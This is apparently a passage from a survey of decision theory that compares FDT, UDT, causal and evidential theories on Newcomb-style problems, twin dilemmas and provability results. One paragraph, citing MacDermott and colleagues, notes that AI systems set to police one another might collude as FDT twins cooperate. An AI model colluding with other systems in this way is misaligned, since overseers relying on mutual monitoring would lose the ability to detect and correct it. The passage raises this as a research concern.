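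Another possible repair is to make FDT agents differ slightly. If each had a random bit in her program and used it to choose between two acts, her choice would differ from her copy's half the time. However, someone who also copied the bit could still punish her. Agents who can tell themselves apart might also stop regarding their choices as linked, and they would then lose their reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

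Causal theorists can use the copy-punishing game to challenge the defence of Newcomb's problem. On that defence, two-boxers can't complain because anyone could have won the million by predictably taking one box. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent can't complain about the copy-punishing game, because anyone can win it by doing what the copy doesn't do. FDT's proponents will answer that the FDT agent can't do this, because if she had acted differently, the copy would have too. But a causal theorist holds the copy's act fixed and concludes that she could have won. So calling the game unfair for this reason assumes FDT's account of what depends on a choice, and on this point Schwarz is right that the standard is tailored to FDT.

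### Procreation

Schwarz offers a less artificial case, with a relative in place of the copy. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing very highly, even if he is miserable. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have been born, so FDT recommends having them.

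Suppose that existing is worth 10 to him and having children would cost him 6. Let *q* be the probability that he would not have existed if FDT had recommended against children. By FDT's calculation, having children is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and not having them is worth (1 − *q*) × 10, so he has children if *q* is more than 60%. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and gets 10.

This problem also passes the replacement test. Anyone with that father gets 10 if he has no children, whatever theory he follows. As in the copy-punishing game, the FDT agent does worse because the problem contains someone else who computes his decision function. Under a theory that first updated on his existence, he would not have children, since whether he exists would already be settled.

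A commenter on Schwarz's essay objected that the case is impossible if the father is certain to have decided as the son does. The father would have had children only because his own father faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. The first ancestor would have had no such reason and so would have had no children. This objection doesn't apply to the case Schwarz intended, in which the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and their decisions need not match. Schwarz answered that nothing in such a case is impossible.

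The commenter also argued that, when the match is uncertain, FDT still does better because it makes its followers more likely to exist. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better. Whether such a sense exists depends on how people acquire their decision theories. Schwarz is right if sons choose a theory independently of their fathers, because teaching one generation CDT then makes that generation happier.

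The comparison changes if children follow the same theory as their parents. Suppose everyone who has children has exactly one. A family of FDT followers gets 4 in every generation, while a family of CDT followers gets 10 once and then dies out. After three generations, the FDT family has received 12 and the CDT family 10. The commenter's second reply therefore succeeds if we count never being born as a loss, as Schwarz's character does. But every living FDT follower is still worse off than a living CDT follower.

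Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by this test, but he concedes that he can't prove the test is the more adequate one. It favors CDT, much as the wide class favors UDT, because it ignores how an agent's way of deciding affects which problems she meets. UDT agents gain most of their advantage from that effect.

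### What the provability results prove

Around 2015, Benja Fallenstein replaced the informal notion of fairness with a mathematical one. Her results concern modal UDT, a proof-searching version of UDT. She described agents and problems as formulas in provability logic, which deals with what the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove. The setting has several limits:

- There are finitely many acts and ranked outcomes, and nothing depends on chance.
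- The problem can run the agent's program, but the agent can only prove things about the problem.
- The agent can always tell whether a proof exists.

A problem is fair in this setting if one can prove that any two agents who perform the same act get the same outcome. Each act *i* then has a definite outcome, *f*(*i*), whoever performs it.

Fallenstein first proved that no decision theory of this kind does best in every fair problem. Given any such theory T, one can build an "evil" problem that computes what T does in that same problem. Anyone who does what T does gets the second-best outcome, and anyone who does something else gets the best, so a simple rival beats T. This is the copy-punishing game in mathematical form, and it satisfies the definition of fairness.

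Her second result is positive. For every provably fair problem, there is a true statement that one can add to the axioms of arithmetic so that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent. The added statement lists the outcome of every act. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let *j* be the best outcome that any act leads to. With the list among its axioms, the agent can prove that a certain act leads to *j*.
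2. The agent looks for proofs about the best outcomes first, so it will find this proof unless it finds one about a better outcome earlier.
3. Suppose it did find a proof that some act leads to an outcome better than *j*. It would perform that act.
4. Its axioms are true, so it would then get that outcome. But no act leads to anything better than *j*, so no such proof exists.
5. The agent therefore performs an act that leads to *j*.

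The two results are compatible because the added statement can differ from problem to problem. Suppose an agent using only standard arithmetic goes left in its evil problem and gets the second-best outcome. If we add the true statement that going right leads to the best outcome, the improved agent goes right and gets that outcome. But the problem was built around the original agent, and someone can build a new evil problem around the improved one. Fallenstein showed that for each fair problem, some version of UDT does best, which is much weaker than showing that one version does best in all of them.

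Adding a list of outcomes also comes close to giving the agent the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reduces this worry by comparing modal UDT with a particular rival. If the agent can prove from its axioms what the rival does in a fair problem and what outcome it gets, the agent does at least as well as the rival. Because the problem is fair, the agent can prove that it would get the same outcome by acting the same way, so its search ends with that outcome or a better one.

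Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff simplified this further, so that the agent no longer needs a special list. It needs only a strong enough axiom that arithmetic is consistent, that arithmetic with this fact added is also consistent, and so on for enough steps. Unlike the list, such an axiom contains no information about a particular problem. But harder problems can require more steps, and no fixed number is enough for all of them.

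### Predictors that use proofs

The optimality results cover a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent's program, but not one in which the predictor fills box B only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. Two agents might both take one box when the predictor can prove this about only one of them, so agents who act alike can get different outcomes. Researchers who programmed modal UDT found that, against a predictor using standard arithmetic, modal UDT performed its default act, the one it falls back on when it finds no useful proof, so it gets the million only if its programmer made one-boxing the default.

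Agents that don't use UDT face the same difficulty, as two simpler problems show. An agent gets a prize in the first problem if arithmetic proves that it will go left, and in the second if arithmetic proves that it will go right. Always going left wins the first and always going right wins the second, but no agent in Fallenstein's setting can win both. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so all the agent's proof searches would succeed and it would do the same thing in both problems. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. It therefore can't prove that the agent goes left in the first problem and right in the second.

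A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* points out that a stronger predictor makes this pair winnable, because an agent could then do one thing if its search for a proof succeeds and another if it fails. The post considers an agent whose later searches can assume that the axioms used in its earlier ones are consistent. It gives an example in which even a predictor with still stronger axioms cannot foresee what this agent does. It also describes a decision problem involving such a predictor in which this more capable version of UDT earns less than an agent that always performs the same act.

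## Whether causal and evidential theories can win the same problems

FDT departs from CDT by having its followers choose policies without conditioning on observations and rely on logical dependence. If either change alone were enough to win, or if ordinary CDT could win once we describe the problems properly, philosophers would have less reason to adopt a new theory.

### Six theories and three problems

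*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two changes. Its graphs have one variable for the agent's act and another for her decision rule, which is her policy in a problem with a single decision. The paper calls a theory updateful if the agent chooses an act after conditioning on her observations, and updateless if she chooses a rule without conditioning on them.

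They also distinguish the evidential, causal and functional ways of scoring a choice, which EDT, CDT and FDT use respectively. Each can be updateful or updateless, which gives six theories. Ordinary EDT and CDT are updateful, and FDT is the updateless functional theory.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
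| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The updateless CDT agent takes one box because the forecast depends physically on her policy. If she intervenes on the policy, the forecast changes, and one-boxing earns far more. With transparent boxes, she also has to stop conditioning on what she sees. If she chose a policy but still conditioned on seeing the full box, the million would be there under every policy, and taking both boxes would earn more.

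No physical path of this kind connects her to her twin. Suppose a compiler turns one piece of source code into a working policy for each of two machines. Changing the policy on one machine doesn't change the other, so the updateless CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed and defects for the extra $1,000. An FDT agent imagines the shared code compiling differently, which would change both machines, so cooperating looks better to it. Ignoring observations doesn't lead the CDT agent to cooperate, because the twins observe nothing before they choose.

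MacDermott and colleagues think the difference matters for AI systems because people can copy and inspect the systems' code. Some safety proposals use several AI systems to police one another and rely on them not to collude. Such a scheme could fail if the systems cooperated the way FDT twins do.

Updateless EDT matches FDT in all three problems. It also does so in XOR blackmail, because an agent who compares policies before any letter arrives finds that refusers lose less on average. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and that the two differ only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT is also easier to apply, because it requires only records of how agents with various policies fared, and no account of logical dependence.

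Records can mislead an updateless EDT agent, though. If she knew only the overall figures, she would take one box against Sjölander's predictor who looks only at age, and lose $1,000. An updateless CDT agent could avoid this mistake by using the results of a trial that assigned policies at random before the forecast. Such a trial would measure nearly the same thing as Sjölander's score for a decision theory.

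### What a CDT agent would change about herself

Updateless CDT recommends one-boxing only if it chooses the policy from a point of view earlier than whatever the predictor examines. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor who bases the prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. CDT still recommends taking both boxes from any point of view after her birth.

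The CDT agent who can rewrite herself at noon adopts one-boxing only where the rewriting can still affect what the predictor will examine. She adopts it for predictors who will scan her later and keeps two-boxing for those who already have. If a predictor will forecast her choice tomorrow using only the DNA in a blood sample, she remains a two-boxer even though nobody has made the forecast yet, because becoming a one-boxer can't alter her DNA and would cost her $1,000.

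The same reasoning applies to twins. If someone will copy her at one o'clock and have her play against the copy, she should make herself a cooperator at noon. Both will then cooperate, and she will get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, whichever of the two she turns out to be. If the copy was made at eleven, she still defects. After noon she does as well as an FDT agent against the predictors and copies that her rewriting can influence, but no better than before against the rest.

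How much of an advantage this leaves FDT depends on how early an agent can change. A programmer can choose how an AI system makes decisions before it meets anyone. Humans can't rewrite themselves at will, and some of what a predictor might examine dates from before they could reason. Even so, a causal theorist can say that CDT advises people to acquire most of the habits that FDT's proponents admire, and that acquiring the others would cause no benefit.

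### Earlier arguments from commitment and disposition

Before anyone proposed FDT, philosophers had found other ways to justify similar choices. MacDermott and colleagues cite David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) and Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) as proposals to select the best policy instead of the best act. The agent asks what she would have wanted to commit herself to at an earlier time. That time can be hypothetical, so she needn't have foreseen the problem or had any means of binding herself. On this approach, the hitchhiker pays the driver even though she never made a binding promise.

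A hypothetical commitment removes the arbitrary deadline at noon, but someone must then decide how far back to go, which is the difficulty UDT has with priors. Meacham also had to deal with a flaw in some versions of the transparent problem. In these versions, the predictor fills box B if she expects one-boxing, but the rule doesn't specify what the agent will see. An agent who takes one box only when the million is missing would make every prediction wrong. According to MacDermott and colleagues, Meacham barred agents from having such policies. Drescher's version avoids the flaw because the predictor forecasts only the response to a full box.

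Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal theorists should take one box without changing what they evaluate. As Neal reports his view, the agent has in effect decided before the prediction, even if she has never considered the question, because her later deliberation only reveals an opinion she already held. The decision then comes early enough to cause the forecast, and CDT recommends one-boxing. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. Spohn's position is stronger against a very accurate predictor, since whatever the predictor examined must already indicate what the agent will conclude if she reconsiders. But an early state that leads to a decision isn't obviously the decision itself. It could equally be a common cause of the decision and the forecast, and in that case CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

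### Predictors that rely on statistics

Neal defends CDT without these additions. He thinks taking both boxes is right against any predictor that could exist today. He also thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that CDT would then recommend taking one box.

A realistic predictor sorts people into categories and records how often people in each category take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one. She is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. An EDT agent who knows only this accuracy expects $770,000 from taking one box and $231,000 from taking both.

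To collect the records, the predictor would have to persuade earlier participants that an accurate predictor already existed. Shafir and Tversky did something similar in 1992, when they falsely told 40 people that a computer program had forecast their choices from their earlier answers to prisoner's dilemma questions. Of these people, 65% took one box. Neal reports that a simple rule applied to those earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time, though this is probably too high because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people. The stakes were only about a dollar.

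Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor is right about 80% of the residents, perhaps by using library records or bowling scores. A resident doesn't know which differences matter, so her choice is evidence of what the predictor expected. But if she knew exactly how her background had influenced both her choice and the forecast, she would see that taking both boxes earned $1,000 more. Neal argues that if this holds for every set of influences she might discover, it also holds while she doesn't know them.

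Ahmed rejects this step. The agent's choice is evidence of what the box contains before she learns the influences, but not afterwards, so an evidentialist can treat these as different problems with different answers. Assuming that only causes matter in both would beg the question against EDT.

Suppose the forecast depends on a gene, half of all people have each variant, and the agent can take a test that reveals hers. In a similar smoking case, Neal says that an EDT agent would apparently pay for the test and then smoke whatever it showed, which he finds irrational. But if taking the test gives no evidence about the gene, an EDT agent would avoid it. With 80% accuracy, an untested EDT agent takes one box and expects $800,000. Once tested, she would take both boxes whatever the result, and before the test she expects only $501,000 from doing so. She would therefore pay up to $299,000 to avoid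 a free test. This is still awkward for evidentialists, but the problem is the aversion to information that Wells had already found, rather than a willingness to pay for useless information.

### One forecast for a whole population

Neal uses an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem to separate one-boxing from the idea that the predictor has insight into the individual agent. A predictor surveys the adults of Toronto and makes a single forecast for all of them. If it predicts that most of them will take one box, it puts $1 million in everyone's box B. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A typical Torontonian can treat her own choice as evidence of what the majority will choose, so EDT recommends taking one box. But everyone's box B has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

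This removes the usual comparison of earnings, but another comparison favours one-boxing. A city full of one-boxers is much richer than a city full of two-boxers, so a policy-maker who could teach the whole city before the survey would teach one-boxing. But a single resident, whose choice hardly affects the survey, gains by taking both boxes. Neal thinks decision theory should address the resident's choice rather than the policy-maker's.

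Neal classes the prisoner's dilemma with this case, because another prisoner who resembles the agent predicts her no better than he predicts anyone else of her type. An EDT agent may cooperate on very slight evidence. Suppose she has seen similar people choose, half of whom cooperated, and she treats her own choice as one more observation. Neal calculates that she will cooperate unless she has seen about a thousand people choose, given the payoffs from Newcomb's problem.

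He uses voting as an example in which evidential reasoning looks less attractive. A selfish voter who supports the liberal candidate is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She treats her decision to vote as evidence only about whether other conscientious people will vote, and most of them are conservatives. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home, because voting would be bad news about the result. A CDT agent may also stay at home, but only because one vote is unlikely to matter and voting takes time.

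### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal thinks a predictor can't reach 99.99% accuracy using statistics, because a person's choice may depend on something like a stray memory or a broken pencil. The predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings in detail. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whatever works like a conscious mind is one, so the simulated person would be conscious and couldn't tell that she wasn't the real one. If the person choosing is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty.

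Suppose that either version of the agent wants the real one to be rich. The table gives the real agent's winnings.

| Which one she is | What the other does | If she takes one box | If she takes both | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Real | Takes both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated | Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
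| Simulated | Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. If she thinks it equally likely that she is real or simulated, the causal gain from one-boxing is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

The other version's choice doesn't affect this figure, so CDT recommends one box however well the two match. EDT also recommends one box, with a gain of R × $999,000, where R is the predictor's accuracy. With *s* for her probability of being the simulation, one-boxing is causally better when

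*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000,

which means *s* > 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%. Even a slight suspicion that she is inside the predictor's computer is enough.

The argument fails if the simulated agent doesn't care about the real one. Her choice then matters to her only if she is real, and CDT recommends both boxes. Dai imagined such a selfish agent when he explained why someone might refuse to take the bomb. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, because the agent never knows that she isn't the real one, and he doubts that it is coherent. CDT therefore recommends one box only if the agent cares about her copies, which Dai found that UDT also requires.

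Neal also doubts that anyone could simulate a human so closely. Quantum physics rules out perfect copying, and for some people a tiny inaccuracy would change their decision. A program on a digital computer is easy to copy exactly, but he sets that case aside, partly because he is unsure whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings.

### Choosing at random

Nozick's predictor leaves box B empty for anyone who randomises. Neal calls this rule unmotivated and compares it to punishing participants whose reasoning involves logarithms. Without the rule, randomising can be the best policy.

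Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. If every version of the agent takes one box with probability *p*, at least two of the simulations do so with probability

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

and the real agent expects $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is about 99.983%, where it exceeds the certain one-boxer's million by eight cents. A lone two-boxer among the simulations does no harm, so a small chance of taking the extra $1,000 is almost free.

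A CDT agent can reach the same answer from the inside. She has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being a simulation. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Her gain from one-boxing is therefore

−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000.

The gain is zero at *p* = 99.983%, so she is content to randomise at that rate. If she were any more likely to one-box, the gain would be negative and she would shift back towards two-boxing.

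But the expression is also negative when *p* is zero. An agent who expects all her versions to take both boxes sees that no single simulation can change the majority, so she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. CDT thus allows a policy worth a million dollars and another worth a thousand, and which one the agent follows may depend on her initial expectations. UDT doesn't have this problem, because a UDT agent compares values of *p* directly.

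Neal also uses randomisation to answer Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem. Box A is empty, and box B holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
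|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, a CDT agent will bet "right" when the time comes. Yet each plan that ends in that bet pays $50 less than another plan, whatever the forecast was. Ahmed wanted to show that a CDT agent, like a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, can end up certain that she could have done better.

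Neal replies that nobody could set up this problem for CDT agents by ordinary means. An agent who tries to choose a whole plan by CDT will waver, because leaning towards one box makes taking both look better, and vice versa. Her final choice depends on exactly when she stops, so a statistical predictor couldn't be right about her 75% of the time. If the predictor simulates her instead, Neal finds several stable answers in some versions of the problem. Neal picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is to take one box and bet "right", as EDT also recommends.

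He suggests that the box sale Oesterheld and Conitzer describe might be impossible for the same reason, but leaves this open. A buyer who wavers unpredictably between two boxes would make the seller's predictions inaccurate. This defence is weaker if the buyer is a program that the seller can read, because she can work through the rules that govern its wavering.

### Whether self-locating beliefs can do the work in general

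Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can recommend the policy that would be best to adopt in advance in every predictor problem, if the agent has suitable self-locating beliefs. These are beliefs about where in the world she is, such as whether she is in the real room or the simulated one.

An example with a 75% accurate predictor shows why the choice of beliefs is controversial. The predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills box B at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills box B only if the simulation one-boxes. In advance, the expected value of one-boxing is $750,000 and that of two-boxing is $251,000. The controversy is over what probability the agent should assign to being the simulation once she faces the boxes.

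This is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a coin determines whether experimenters wake someone once or twice. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between the two agents who exist on tails, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being simulated. "Thirders" weight each outcome by the number of agents in it, so that chance is 1/3.

Both views recommend one-boxing here, but they differ when the predictor is barely better than chance. Let the predictor simulate the agent with probability *t* and otherwise guess at random, so that her accuracy R is (1 + *t*)/2. A thirder thinks she is simulated with probability *t*/(1 + *t*) and real with probability 1/(1 + *t*). CDT then tells her to take one box when

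*t* × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means *t* > 0.1%, or R > 50.05%. This is exactly the accuracy at which one-boxing becomes the best policy in advance. A halfer doesn't switch until about 50.1%, so for a narrow range of predictors she chooses the worse policy.

The harder cases are those in which nobody runs a simulation. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora, who will wake twice without remembering the other occasion and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

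F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, found the majority choice and followed it five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore reason as if six simulations existed besides herself, and assign a probability of only 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. She must also want the real Dorothea to do well even if she herself is a process inside Theodora's head. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Dorothea's best policy in advance is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is worth 2.19 to her, compared with 2.08 for always cooperating or always defecting.

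Only certain polynomials correspond exactly to a set of simulations. Cooper and colleagues show that approximate models can handle any dependence that has no sudden jumps, and they give a rule for assigning the beliefs directly when the dependence is smooth. With the exact models or the direct rule, CDT permits the policy that is best in advance. With approximate models, CDT policies come as close to it as one likes. But in some problems with jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT always agree with the best policy. Nozick's treatment of randomisers involves a jump, because the forecast changes abruptly as soon as one-boxing is less than certain.

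"Include" is an important qualification, as MacAskill's Bomb problem shows. Suppose the simulated agent is conscious, sees a bomb in Left, and cares about the real agent, and suppose the predictor's rare errors occur after the simulation.

If she expects to take Left, the real agent will see a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases. When she sees one, she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the real agent $100. CDT then recommends Left unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶, the same threshold as for UDT. If she expects to take Right, the real agent will nearly always see a bomb. She is then as likely to be real as simulated, and CDT recommends taking Right and paying the $100.

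Either expectation is self-confirming. A causal theorist could add a rule for choosing the most profitable of the permitted policies, as Neal does in the insurance problem, but the agent would then compare policies much as a UDT agent does.

The beliefs themselves also need a defence when the predictor doesn't simulate the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how it behaves or functions, so a forecast certain to match her act might count as a copy of her. Someone who rejects logical dependence as too obscure may find this no clearer. On their proposal, though, the agent supposes that she controls either the act or the forecast, without knowing which, whereas an FDT agent supposes that she controls both.

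### What is left for FDT

Neal thinks FDT adds little for either of his two kinds of predictor. If the predictor uses categories and FDT recommends taking both boxes, FDT's proponents can no longer argue for it on the basis that it wins, which is close to MacAskill's objection. FDT might instead recommend one box because past participants, who supplied the predictor's data, used the same decision function, but Neal finds this rather extravagant. If the predictor simulates the agent, CDT already recommends one box. FDT would be needed only for a model too good to count as statistics but not good enough to be conscious, and Neal says it is hard to know whether any such models exist.

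Such models seem easy to find, at least for computer programs. A predictor can read a short program and deduce that it will return "one-box" without running it or creating a conscious being who might wonder where she is. The forecast still depends on the program's logic, so an FDT program gets the million and an ordinary CDT program doesn't.

CDT also does not generally win the prisoner's dilemma between twins. Each twin wants money for herself, and neither is a simulation whose only role is to fill the other's box. Even if a twin forgets which one she is, defecting earns $1,000 more for whichever one she turns out to be. A CDT agent therefore cooperates only if she cares about her twin's winnings or adopts beliefs like Dorothea's. Neal accepts defection as the rational choice and attributes our discomfort to moral feelings that the problem tells us to ignore.

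### Agents that plan for the worst case

Some researchers have looked for a decision procedure in theories of learning instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, assumes that the environment responds to the program's acts and not to its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bell and others on cases where this assumption fails. In these cases, programs that learn the value of each act can settle only on policies that still look best once adopted, and they may never reach the policy that earns the most reward.

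An infra-Bayesian agent is meant for situations in which it has no good basis for assigning probabilities to some of the possibilities. It keeps a set of ways to evaluate a policy and scores the policy by the lowest result. Each evaluation has the form

λ × E(reward) + *b*,

where the expectation uses one probability distribution, λ is a weight and *b* is a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent moves their value into *b* instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made in advance, which is also the purpose of updatelessness.

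To represent a predictor, Aryal and colleagues let the agent's beliefs about the world depend on the policy it is evaluating. In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds $1 and box B holds $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's probability *p* of one-boxing and expects one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average reward is therefore

10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*).

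Raising *p* increases the reward when 10 × (2α − 1) > 1, or α > 55%. This is Lewis's threshold for a large prize ten times the small one. The experiment measured the agent's average reward and its rate of one-boxing over 1,000 episodes at different predictor accuracies. The agent took one box when accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below, and earned the highest reward available.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent chooses correctly for the right reason, whereas an EDT agent would take one box for the wrong reason. Their experiment can't support that contrast, because they report no runs with EDT or CDT agents. They also gave their agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown risk to guard against. Any program that maximised the same formula over *p* would have made the same choices.
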